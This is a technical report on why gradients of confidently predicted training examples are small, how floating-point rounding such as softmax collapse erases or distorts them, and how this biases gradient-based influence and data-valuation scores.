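# Gradients of Confidently Predicted Examples and How Far Analyses Can Trust Them

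## How a confident prediction shrinks the gradient

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A loss function measures how badly the network predicted the right answer for a training example. The gradient of the loss consists of its derivatives with respect to every parameter, and a training step moves the parameters slightly against the gradient to reduce the loss.

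Researchers also use gradients to study data. The derivative of one example's loss, called its per-example gradient, describes how training on that example would change the model. Two examples with similar gradients would change it in similar ways. But when the model already predicts an example with near certainty, its loss and gradient are both almost zero. This is inconvenient because these are often the examples the model has learned best.

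This report considers four uses of gradients. One is influence estimation, which estimates how much each training example changed a model's behavior. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) divides the methods into those that retrain the model on different subsets of the data and those that compare the gradients of training and test examples.

Data valuation estimates how much an example contributes, often to the model's overall performance rather than to a single prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat the term as another name for influence analysis, and the two share many calculations.

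Data selection and curricula are ways to choose which examples a model should train on next and in what order. For instance, the method in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019) picks examples for people to label partly by the size of their last-layer gradients, so it tends to skip examples the model is already confident about.

Researchers inspect a trained model by starting from a behavior and working back to the parameters, tokens or documents behind it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that people might rely on such methods to protect copyright and trace misaligned behavior.

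### Logits, probabilities and loss

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a raw score for coming next. An image classifier does the same with labels. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that token i with logit zᵢ gets

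pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the logit for "chicken" is 1.2 higher than the logit for "cat", which makes chicken e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable.

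The correct token is the target t, and p is the probability the model gives it. The cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for these models, is −log p. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

A second measure of confidence is handier near certainty, where the probabilities crowd together just below 1. The logit margin is the target's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the others:

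m = zₜ − log Σⱼ≠ₜ exp(zⱼ) = log(p/(1 − p)).

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) expresses the loss as log(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin. When m is large, this is very nearly e^−m, so each additional unit of margin divides the loss by about 2.7.

### The gradient at the logits

To find how the loss responds to each logit, write it out as −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative of the logarithm with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) over the sum, which is just pᵢ. The term −zₜ adds −1 for the target and nothing for the other tokens. So the gradient at the logits is a vector r with entries

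rᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ,

where y is the one-hot target: 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else. The vector r is the model's prediction error, or residual. Its target entry is −(1 − p). Its other entries are the probabilities of the wrong tokens, and these add up to 1 − p. A step of gradient descent on the logits themselves would raise the target and lower its rivals by matching totals, both in proportion to 1 − p. That quantity is the confidence factor.

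The absolute values of the entries sum to exactly 2(1 − p), as Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, note. The ordinary Euclidean length is √((1 − p)² + Σᵢ≠ₜ pᵢ²), which also depends on how the leftover probability spreads over the wrong tokens. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) prefers the sum of absolute values partly for this reason. The spread matters little, however. The length is greatest when a single rival holds all the leftover probability, and least when the rivals share it equally. For a vocabulary of V tokens, Yu and colleagues derive

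(1 − p)·√(1 + 1/(V − 1)) ≤ length of r ≤ (1 − p)·√2.

The two bounds are equal when there are only two classes. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the lower bound is within 0.001% of 1 − p, so the way the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens can change the gradient's length by at most a factor of 1.41. The table gives values for a large vocabulary.

| Target probability p | Loss | Logit margin | Sum of absolute entries | Euclidean length |
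|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.20 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 4.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.014 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 to 0.00014 |

As p rises from 0.9 to 0.9999, the model's top choice stays the same, but the gradient shrinks a thousandfold. Near certainty, the loss almost equals 1 − p, so an example has a low loss exactly when its gradient at the logits is small. The factor 1 − p comes from the choice of loss. The log-odds loss, which is minus the margin, has a gradient in the same direction but without this factor.

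### From the logits to the parameters

The tools described above use gradients with respect to the parameters, which the chain rule gives as Jᵀr. Here r is the residual and J is the Jacobian of the logits, a table with one row per token and one column per parameter, whose entries give the change in each logit for a small change in each parameter. The length of the parameter gradient is at most √2·(1 − p) times the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. As long as that factor stays bounded, the gradient approaches zero as p approaches 1.

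Yu and colleagues point out that a matching lower bound needs a further assumption about J, since a matrix can map some nonzero vectors to zero, and r might be one of them.

The last layer of a language model multiplies a hidden state h, a list of D numbers, by a matrix W to produce V logits. The gradient that travels back to h is Wᵀr, where r is the logit gradient. In the models that Godey and Artzi (2026) trained for *Lost in Backpropagation*, V was 49,152 and D was at most 4,096, so Wᵀ sends at least 45,056 independent directions to zero. They also measured the part of the logit gradient that lies in such directions in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, and found that it has 95–99% of the gradient's length. The surviving part still has between 14% and 31% of the length, because the two parts are perpendicular and so their squared lengths add up, by Pythagoras' theorem. This is in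 line with the cosine similarities they report between the original gradient and its surviving part, which are mostly 0.1 to 0.3.

Godey and Artzi argue that this compression harms training. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, agrees that the compression occurs but disputes that it is harmful. The part of r that never reaches h still trains W, whose gradient is r·hᵀ. When Murugan removed that part from the updates to W in a small byte-level model, validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89. Murugan's largest model has only 2.26 million parameters, compared with about two billion for Godey and Artzi's, so whether the compression harms training at larger scale remains open.

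The size of a gradient depends on which parameters one measures. An output matrix that shares no weights with the input embeddings has a gradient of length at least (1 − p) times the length of h. This lower bound is not guaranteed for earlier layers. It also may not apply to other setups, such as that of Dutulescu and colleagues, who measure gradients in a small adapter attached to a frozen model.

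Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, bound the gradient norm at each layer's activations above and below by multiples of 1 − p. They assume that the Jacobian of every layer has singular values (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors) above some positive constant. They call this assumption unrestrictive, but it is stronger than it looks, because an output layer with more tokens than hidden dimensions always maps some nonzero logit gradients to zero during backpropagation, even when all its singular values are positive. Their measurements are more persuasive than the proof. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model training on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning, the gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p. This factor is therefore a good working guide to gradient size, though two tokens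 with equal p can still have gradients of different sizes because their Jacobians differ.

### A few surprising tokens outweigh many confident ones

A document's loss is the average of its tokens' losses, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. Averaging divides every token's contribution by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change.

If a model gives one token in a 21-token passage a probability of 0.3 and each of the other twenty a probability of 0.999, the surprising token has a confidence factor of 0.7 and the others have 0.001 each, or 0.02 together. The comparisons that follow assume that the Jacobian scales every token's gradient equally. If the twenty small gradients point in exactly the same direction, which maximizes their sum, the single token's gradient is still 35 times as large as theirs combined, and matching it would take 700 such tokens. If the twenty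 are mutually perpendicular, their sum has a length of only about 0.0045, and the ratio is about 157 to 1. The average loss over the passage is 0.058, so by the usual measure the model predicts the passage very well, yet the passage's gradient carries almost no information about twenty of its 21 tokens.

Probabilities this high are common. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while reasoning about competition mathematics. At each token they computed the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how spread out the prediction is. Entropy was above 0.672 for only 20% of the tokens. It was below 0.01 for 50.64% of them, which means the most likely token had a probability above 0.998. The model generated this text itself, and it would presumably assign such high probabilities less often to the tokens in text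 by other authors.

The imbalance also appears during training. In separate runs, Yang and colleagues updated their model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25 or only those above 0.75. The probabilities of the confident tokens changed more when the model trained on the low-probability tokens than when it trained on the confident tokens themselves. A gradient summed over a document can therefore be a poor description of most of its text, even if it accurately describes the next training step.

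### What a small gradient leaves open

The cross-entropy gradient is small at high confidence, as a matter of arithmetic. Standard software can miscalculate it, because rounding can turn a small gradient into an exact zero, as Barron and colleagues show. People disagree about whether we can infer anything from a small gradient about what the model learned from an example, and neither of these facts settles the question.

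A toy model shows that an example's gradient can be near zero whether the example is responsible for all of the model's training or almost none of it. The model has one parameter, equal to its logit margin on its only training example. The parameter starts at 0, where p = 0.5, and training raises it to 9.21, where p = 0.9999. The gradient is now 0.0001, yet the example caused the entire increase, since p would have stayed at 0.5 without it. If the training data also included an exact duplicate, each copy would end up with a gradient about as small, but removing one and retraining would change almost nothing, because the other would raise the parameter nearly as far.

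Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) name this distinction in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. An example's contribution is what it added during training, and the natural way to measure it is to retrain without the example. Its sensitivity is how much the finished model would respond to the example now. To measure sensitivity, they train two copies of the finished model further, one on the full dataset and one on the dataset minus the example, and compare the outputs. They show mathematically that several popular gradient scores, including influence functions, approximate the result of this further training when it is brief. In their experiments, simple comparisons of gradients sometimes tracked the result closely at first but less closely as the training went on. Influence functions tracked it more steadily, but never as closely as the simple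 comparisons did at their best.

A gradient computed on a finished model shows what more training would change. This may be quite different from what past training changed, largely because of when the gradient is measured. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual validation tokens while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. A typical token's loss stayed on a high plateau, then dropped within a short window to a lower one. For a token that the model ends up predicting confidently, a measurement at the end of training falls on the lower plateau, long after the learning took place. Because these were validation tokens, the curves show when the model picked up a pattern but not which documents taught it. They also show that a flat loss curve doesn't imply a small gradient, since the loss barely moves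 on the high plateau even though the model still gets the token wrong and 1 − p is large.

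## When rounding erases or distorts a small gradient

Computers keep a fixed number of bits for each number and round off the rest. The rounding error is harmless for most gradients, but the gradient of a confidently predicted example can be smaller than the error in the probability it is computed from. Standard code may then return zero for part of the gradient, or return values that are mostly rounding error.

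### Underflow and absorption

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. Its exponent gives the scale, and its significand holds a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighboring numbers grows with their size. In fp32, the standard 32-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012, while the gaps near 10⁻³⁰ are roughly 10⁻³⁷. A computer can therefore accurately store a wrong token's tiny probability, but not 1 minus that probability.

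Other formats divide their bits differently. fp64 has twice as many bits as fp32 and far more precision. fp16 and bf16 both use 16 bits. Qiu and Yao (2026) explain in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* that bf16 covers the same range as fp32 but with much less precision, while fp16 is more precise than bf16 but has a narrow range.

Small numbers can disappear in two ways. Underflow happens when a result is too small for the format and becomes zero. Absorption happens when a computer adds two numbers of very different sizes and the sum rounds back to the larger one. In fp32, 10⁻¹⁰ is far too large to underflow, but 1 + 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to exactly 1.

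### How the loss becomes exactly zero

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "softmax collapse" for an absorption error in the usual cross-entropy code. The code first subtracts the largest logit from all of them so that the exponentials can't overflow. When the model is confidently right, the largest logit is the target's, so its shifted value is 0 and its exponential is 1. The exponentials of the wrong tokens add up to e^−m, where m is the logit margin, so the softmax denominator is 1 + e^−m.

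If e^−m is less than half the gap between 1 and the next larger floating-point number, this denominator rounds to 1. Its logarithm, the loss, is then zero. The computed target probability is 1, so the target's gradient, p − 1, is also zero. The wrong tokens' gradients stay accurate because the code computes them without adding their exponentials to 1. The computed gradient's entries therefore sum to about e^−m, when they should sum to zero.

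In *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Maaz (2026) derives the margin m at which this begins. With b significant bits, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is 2^(1−b). Adding e^−m to 1 therefore has no effect when e^−m is below half that gap, 2^−b, which happens when m is greater than b·ln 2. The target probability at that threshold is 1/(1 + 2^−b).

| Format | Significant bits | Gap just above 1 | Smallest number at full precision | Margin where collapse begins | Target probability there |
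|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 0.0078 | 1 × 10⁻³⁸ | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| fp16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 | 0.9995 |
| fp32 | 24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻³⁸ | 16.6 | 0.99999994 |
| fp64 | 53 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 36.7 | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Prieto and colleagues put the fp32 threshold nearer 16 because they count the whole gap above 1 rather than half of it. The thresholds assume that the code sums the wrong tokens' terms before adding the 1. If it started from 1 and added the terms for 50,000 equally unlikely tokens one at a time, each could be lost to rounding, even though together the tokens held 0.3% of the probability. GPU code sums in parallel, which makes this worst case unlikely.

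Barron and colleagues give an example with the logits [9, −9, −9], with the first as the target. Each wrong logit is 18 below the target, so its exponential relative to the target's is e^−18, or 1.52 × 10⁻⁸. Their sum is 3.05 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a margin of 17.3, just above the fp32 threshold. The true loss is 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ and the true gradient is [−3.05, 1.52, 1.52] × 10⁻⁸. Standard fp32 code returns a loss of zero and the gradient [0, 1.52, 1.52] × 10⁻⁸.

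The target's gradient becomes coarse well before it becomes zero. Just below 1, neighboring representable numbers are 2^−b apart, so p − 1 can only be a multiple of 2^−b. In bf16, a target entry that should be −0.01 becomes about −0.0078 or −0.0117, an error of at least 17%. In fp32, the error at the same probability is negligible.

### How often collapse occurs

Training code usually avoids the low bf16 threshold. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice as training in bf16 but calculating the loss in fp32. This makes 16.6 the relevant margin for most language models, although an analysis script that never converts its bf16 logits to fp32 could still hit the threshold of 5.5. Converting them can't recover digits that bf16 has already dropped. A bf16 logit between 16 and 32 is a multiple of 1/8, so rounding two such logits can change the ratio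 of their probabilities by up to 13%, which distorts the small gradient but doesn't erase it.

Target probabilities as high as 0.99999994 do occur in language modeling. Liu and colleagues trained a GPT model with 110 million parameters on web text. In each training step, roughly 4,000 of about 130,000 tokens (3%) had a loss of exactly zero. Many of these came from templates, such as the "org" in "example.org" or the "last" in forms that ask for a first and last name. The run had no weight decay, a common technique that restrains the logits by shrinking parameters a little at every step. Barron and colleagues consider logit margins this large uncommon in standard large-scale training. The 3% may therefore be higher than in an ordinary run, but it shows that collapse also happens outside toy problems.

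### The remaining gradient points in the wrong direction

With its largest entry gone, the gradient has a different direction as well as a smaller length. The following derivation of the size of this error is this report's own. Divide each wrong token's probability by 1 − p to get its share of the remaining probability. The shares add up to 1. Call the length of the vector of shares s. Then

true gradient = (1 − p) · (−1, shares), with length (1 − p)·√(1 + s²)

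computed gradient = (1 − p) · (0, shares), with length (1 − p)·s.

The dot product of the two is (1 − p)²·s², and dividing it by both lengths gives

cosine = s / √(1 + s²).

With a single competitor, s is 1 and the cosine is 0.71. In the example with logits [9, −9, −9], two competitors split the remaining probability equally, so s is 0.71 and the cosine is 0.58. If n competitors share it equally, the cosine is 1/√(n + 1). For 50,000 competitors the cosine is 0.0045, so the computed gradient is almost perpendicular to the true one.

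This hardly matters in a raw gradient, because the missing entry is at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ in fp32, and one ordinary token with a target probability of 0.9 has a confidence factor over a million times larger. But some tools divide each gradient by its length (unit normalization), which enlarges the error by giving the corrupted direction the same weight as every correct one. The risk is greatest when a tool scores single tokens, or passages in which nearly every token has collapsed.

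The error also spreads backward through the network. The output matrix's gradient has the same cosine as the logit gradient, because it is the logit gradient multiplied by the hidden state. The hidden state should receive the sum of pⱼ(wⱼ − wₜ) over the wrong tokens, where wⱼ and wₜ are the rows of the output matrix for a wrong token and the target. After collapse it receives only the sum of pⱼwⱼ. Subtracting wₜ removes any component common to all rows from the correct gradient, but that component stays in the corrupted one. Liu and colleagues point out that the rows in language models can have a large common mean, because some tokens are much more frequent than others. Two unrelated collapsed tokens could then appear similar only because both gradients contain this mean. This is a prediction from the algebra that no published experiment seems to have tested.

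In a documented case, however, collapse misled a different kind of gradient analysis. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) studied image classifiers that seemed to become resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that cause a wrong answer, when training continued long after they had fitted their data. The attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. In a ResNet18 network trained with cross-entropy, rescaling the logits before computing the loss removed almost all of the resistance. The network was still vulnerable, and the attack had failed because its gradients had become uninformative. This case is extreme because the networks had gone through up to a million updates without the normalization layers that usually limit the size of the logits.

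### A loss function that avoids the collapse

Barron and colleagues fix the problem by computing the margin from the wrong tokens alone and then using log1p, a standard function that calculates log(1 + x) accurately for small x. This avoids adding 1 to e^−m directly. They set the target's gradient to minus the sum of the other entries, so the total is zero. The method stays accurate in fp32 up to a margin of about 88, where underflow begins.

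They tested the correction on grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In their main task, addition modulo 31, a small transformer trains on half of the possible pairs (a, b) and learns the remainder of a + b after division by 31. The table shows test accuracy and final margin with the optimizer's usual settings for numerical stability.

| Precision at the loss | Standard loss: accuracy | Standard loss: margin | Corrected loss: accuracy | Corrected loss: margin |
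|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 93.3 ± 7.4% | 5.1 | 100.0 ± 0.1% | 17.9 |
| fp32 | 94.3 ± 5.4% | 13.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 17.9 |
| fp64 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 17.9 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 17.9 |

Results varied widely between runs, and each setting had only three to five runs. But the margins are consistent with the explanation, since the standard loss fell short only in the two formats whose threshold is below 17.9. The effect was larger on a harder task, predicting a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard loss, test accuracy rose to 61%, then fell to 23% when the margin reached the fp32 threshold. With the corrected loss, it kept rising to 85%.

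The drop comes from how Adam scales gradients: it divides each one by a running average of its recent size. After collapse the gradients are tiny, so the average shrinks. When an example drifts back below the threshold, its target gradient suddenly returns, and Adam divides it by a very small number and takes a huge step. Liu and colleagues removed such loss spikes by computing only the loss in fp64. Prieto and colleagues tested the cause by deliberately setting the target gradients to zero, and generalization stopped much as it does after a real collapse.

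More accurate arithmetic can make logits larger. In Liu and colleagues' language model, the mean logit after 100,000 steps was 183 with the loss computed in fp32 and 498 in fp64. They attribute the difference to growth in the common mean of the output rows, which the rounding errors happened to counteract. Rounding can therefore change the model that training produces, so recomputing a finished model's gradients more accurately corrects the measurement but doesn't show what the model would have learned with exact arithmetic.

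Maaz found that the first published code for the correction returned invalid gradients when all logits but one were effectively minus infinity, which happens routinely in the attention layers of language models. Barron and colleagues have since fixed the code. They say an AI agent introduced the bug while simplifying the code for publication, and that their experiments used a version without it.

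### Gradients that should be zero but aren't

Besides softmax collapse, which erases a real gradient, Barron and colleagues describe softmax cancellation, in which the computed gradient is mostly noise. It affects losses that compare two sets of predictions. In distillation, for example, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The gradient at the student's logits is q − p, where q and p are now the student's and the teacher's probability vectors. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, has the same gradient and is also used as a metric for inspecting models.

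When the two models nearly agree, q and p are nearly equal, so subtracting them cancels their shared digits and leaves mostly rounding error. Libraries also tend to compute q and p with slightly different sequences of operations, so the results can differ even when the logits are identical.

In one example, the teacher's logits are [2, 1, 0], and the student's differ by −10⁻⁷ in the first entry and 10⁻⁷ in the second. The true gradient is [−4.60, 4.14, 0.45] × 10⁻⁸, but standard fp32 code returns [−5.96, 1.45, −0.11] × 10⁻⁸. The second entry is almost three times too small, and the third has the wrong sign. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.88, so the computed gradient still points mostly in the right direction. When the teacher's and student's logits are identical, the true gradient is zero and has no direction, so normalizing the computed gradient scales rounding noise up to unit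 length.

Barron and colleagues avoid the subtraction by working from the difference between the logits. To test whether the noise matters, they trained a student that started with exactly the teacher's weights, so it had nothing to learn. With the standard loss in bf16, the residual gradient was about 10⁻³. Adam amplified it, and the student drifted from the teacher and lost test accuracy. In fp32, the residual was around 10⁻⁸ and the drift was slight. With the corrected loss, the student did not drift in any format. This suggests that cancellation is mainly a danger when comparing very similar models in bf16, such as a model before and after light fine-tuning.

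### From the loss to a stored gradient

Tools that compare training examples usually compute each example's gradient once and save it. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that stores these gradients on disk. The gradients go through several stages before they are saved, and each stage can add rounding errors.

#### The backward pass

When the backward pass carries the gradient from the loss through the network in fp16, the main danger is underflow. The smallest nonzero magnitude fp16 can represent is 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and numbers that small have reduced precision. Converting even a perfectly computed gradient for the logits [9, −9, −9] to fp16 would turn both wrong tokens' entries into zero.

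*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos et al., 2017) introduced loss scaling to keep small gradients from rounding to zero in fp16. The code multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass, which scales every gradient by the same factor, then divides the gradients by that constant before the weight update. One of the paper's object detectors failed to train in fp16 without scaling, and a factor of 8 was enough to match fp32. Some networks need a much larger factor. In a worked example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all first-layer gradients were zero in fp16 without scaling, and 35.9% were still zero with a factor of 65,536. bf16 doesn't need loss scaling because it has the same range as fp32.

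Loss scaling can't undo softmax collapse, because zero times any factor is still zero. According to van den Beemt and colleagues, raising the precision of only the loss and the logit gradients prevents absorption, but preventing underflow also requires higher precision in the backward pass.

bf16 has a different weakness. Its rounding errors are relatively large, and they don't always average out. Qiu and Yao traced a well-known training failure of GPT-2 models to a rounding step inside flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention. The errors in one intermediate result leaned in the same direction across many tokens, so they accumulated in the weight gradients until the loss exploded. Computing that result in fp32 kept training stable. A gradient tool that reuses the same code would inherit such errors even for tokens whose loss is accurate.

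#### Adding up tokens

Absorption can return when code adds the gradients of many tokens. Suppose the tokens in the earlier 21-token passage contribute to some parameter's gradient in proportion to their confidence factors, 0.7 for the surprising token and 0.001 for each of the others. If the running total is in bf16 and starts with the surprising token, all twenty small contributions are lost, because each is less than about 0.002, half the gap between adjacent bf16 values near 0.7. An fp32 total would retain them. Narang and colleagues recommended fp32 for large sums for similar reasons.

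#### Small entries that software skips on purpose

Some software discards small gradients deliberately. Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024) present Cut Cross-Entropy in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*. This method computes the loss without storing the full table of logits. To save time when computing the gradient, it also skips any block of the softmax table in which every probability is below 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024. In the models they examined, typically only about the 50 most likely tokens exceeded this threshold. Skipping these blocks made the gradient computation roughly three times as fast and had no visible effect on the loss when they fine-tuned four models.

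In pretraining, however, validation results got worse because rare tokens received no gradient through the output matrix and the code added up its results in bf16. Wijmans and colleagues therefore offer a variant for pretraining that turns off the filter for the output matrix and uses Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error and adds it back. The variant matched the ordinary loss, but took 313 milliseconds to compute the loss and gradient in their benchmark, compared with 145 for the fast version.

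"Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models" argues that its filter drops only contributions below numerical precision. This is reasonable for the gradient of a whole batch, but not for that of a single confident token. Once the target probability exceeds 0.99976, a margin of 8.3, every wrong token's probability is below the threshold. The code keeps the block containing the target because the target's probability is near 1, but it may skip all the others. This is almost the reverse of softmax collapse, which removes the target's entry and keeps the rest. If only the target's entry is left, the same algebra gives a cosine of 1/√(1 + s²) with the true gradient. That is 0.71 with a single competitor and close to 1 when many competitors share the remaining probability equally.

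A block also covers several tokens, and the code skips it only if it is negligible for all of them, so a confident token's gradient can depend on which other tokens are next to it in the batch. It is better to turn the filter off when computing per-example gradients.

#### Projection and storage

A full gradient is too large to save for every example. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) calculate in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that the gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Tools therefore project the gradient onto a few thousand directions. The method in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) projects the quantities on either side of each layer during the computation, so it never builds the full gradient. Projection multiplies and adds, so it introduces ordinary rounding error but has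 no threshold like that of softmax collapse.

Heo and colleagues save only the sign of each projected gradient coordinate, plus one scale per layer module that records the coordinates' average size. Because each example has its own scales, a small gradient keeps its approximate size. However, the scales are stored in fp16, so they could underflow for an example with an extremely small gradient.

### Tests of precision on influence scores

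Two studies have tested how precision affects scores of this kind, mainly the precision used for storage. Heo and colleagues compared one-bit and 16-bit storage on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. With the same number of coordinates, the two versions agreed about equally well with the ranking from uncompressed gradients. They also checked their one-bit method against retraining on GPT-2, where it predicted the effect of training on different subsets of the data better than other compression methods. However, their main measure for OLMo 2 uses the 20 highest-ranked examples for each query. Examples with tiny gradients rarely rank that high, so errors in their scores would barely affect the measure.

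In *QLESS*, Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) used stored gradients to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples, fine-tuned models on the selection and measured accuracy on three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 71.30% with 16-bit gradients and 70.72% with one-bit gradients. They also reduced the precision of the model's weights while computing the gradients. In that comparison, accuracy was 71.70% with 16-bit weights and 71.82% with 4-bit weights.

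A random 5% of the data gave 70.35% in the first comparison and 70.86% in the second, so careful selection gained only about a point over random selection. With so small a gain, the benchmark can't reveal much about errors in individual scores. The experiments do show that one-bit storage can work better than two-bit storage. Ananta and colleagues' rounding scheme turned most coordinates into zeros at two or four bits, while the one-bit version has no zero and keeps every sign.

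Neither study varied the precision of the loss, where softmax collapse occurs. No published work seems to have compared influence rankings computed with the loss in fp32 to rankings from the same calculation in fp64 or with the corrected loss. The experiment would take little compute, because only the gradients of collapsed tokens would need recomputing. These tokens are easy to find, since their loss is exactly zero and the entries of their logit gradient don't add up to zero.

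## Why influence scores rank well-fitted training examples low

Three well-known influence scores multiply the training example's gradient by other quantities. An example that the model predicts confidently tends to have a small gradient, so it usually gets a low score even when that gradient is exact. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, argue that such scores can miss the examples most responsible for a prediction.

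### Three formulas with a common factor

In the formulas below, we again write the training example's gradient as Jᵀr, with the residual r in bold. The test example is the one whose prediction we want to explain, and g′ is the gradient of its loss.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the test loss would change if someone removed one of the n training examples and retrained the model. They assume that training has reached the minimum of the training loss, then work out how far this minimum moves when the example's weight changes slightly. The answer depends on the example's gradient and on the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. Removing the example lowers its weight by 1/n, so the estimated rise in test loss is

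(1/n) · g′ᵀ H⁻¹ Jᵀ**r**.

In logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the influence score includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the training example's correct label. Apart from its sign, the full score is (1/n)·(1 − p′)·(1 − p)·x′ᵀH⁻¹x, where x is the training input, and x′ and p′ are the same quantities for the test example.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider only the last layer, whose matrix W turns a hidden state h into logits. They train this layer with weight decay of strength λ until the decay exactly balances the gradient of the loss. At that point, W is the sum of −r·hᵀ/(2λn) over all training examples. Multiplying by the test example's hidden state h′ splits the test logits into one contribution from each training example:

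−**r** · (hᵀh′) / (2λn).

A training example's contribution to the logit of its own label is proportional to the residual 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. Unlike the influence function formula, which is an approximation, this one is exact where the loss gradient and weight decay balance. But it describes how the examples' gradients keep weight decay from shrinking the final weights. If many similar examples together offset the decay, each needs only a small residual.

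Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the test loss through training. In the idealized version of their method, TracIn, the model trains on one example at a time, and each example's score is the total drop in test loss over the steps that used it. The scores of all the examples add up to the entire drop in test loss between the start and end of training. Real training uses batches of b examples, so Pruthi and colleagues approximate each example's share of the drop with a dot product:

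Σ (η/b) · g′ᵀ Jᵀ**r**.

The sum covers the steps whose batch contained the example. η is the step size, and the gradients, Jacobian and residual are computed at each of those steps. Saving the model at every step is impractical, so a version called TracInCP instead scores every training example at each of a few saved checkpoints.

The test example's gradient, g′, also contains a residual. When all the scores come from one model, a smaller test gradient shrinks them by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. TracIn sums over training steps, so a smaller test gradient gives less weight to the steps at which the model already predicted the test example confidently.

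### From a low loss to a low rank

Hammoudeh and Lowd call the resulting tendency the low-loss penalty. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Each score contains the training example's residual as a factor.
2. A lower loss means a smaller residual.
3. Losses within a training set differ so much that the other factors often can't make up for a small residual.
4. Some examples with a low loss still have a large effect on the model's predictions.

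If all four are true, the scores will rank some influential examples too low. The formulas establish the first premise.

For the link between loss and residual, Hammoudeh and Lowd prove a theorem about models with a single output a. Suppose the loss ℓ(a) is never negative, has two derivatives and is strictly convex, which means that its slope always increases with a. Suppose also that the loss either always decreases as a grows or is symmetric around zero. Then

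if ℓ(a) < ℓ(a′), then |dℓ/da| at a < |dℓ/da| at a′.

If the loss always decreases as a increases, a lower loss means a larger a. Convexity makes the slope higher there, but it is still negative, so it is closer to zero. A symmetric convex loss has zero slope at its center, and on either side the slope also gets closer to zero as the loss falls.

Logistic loss is a decreasing loss of this kind when a is the logit margin. The size of its slope is 1 − p, which equals 1 − e^−loss, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Squared loss is symmetric when a is the prediction error, and the size of its slope is proportional to the square root of the loss.

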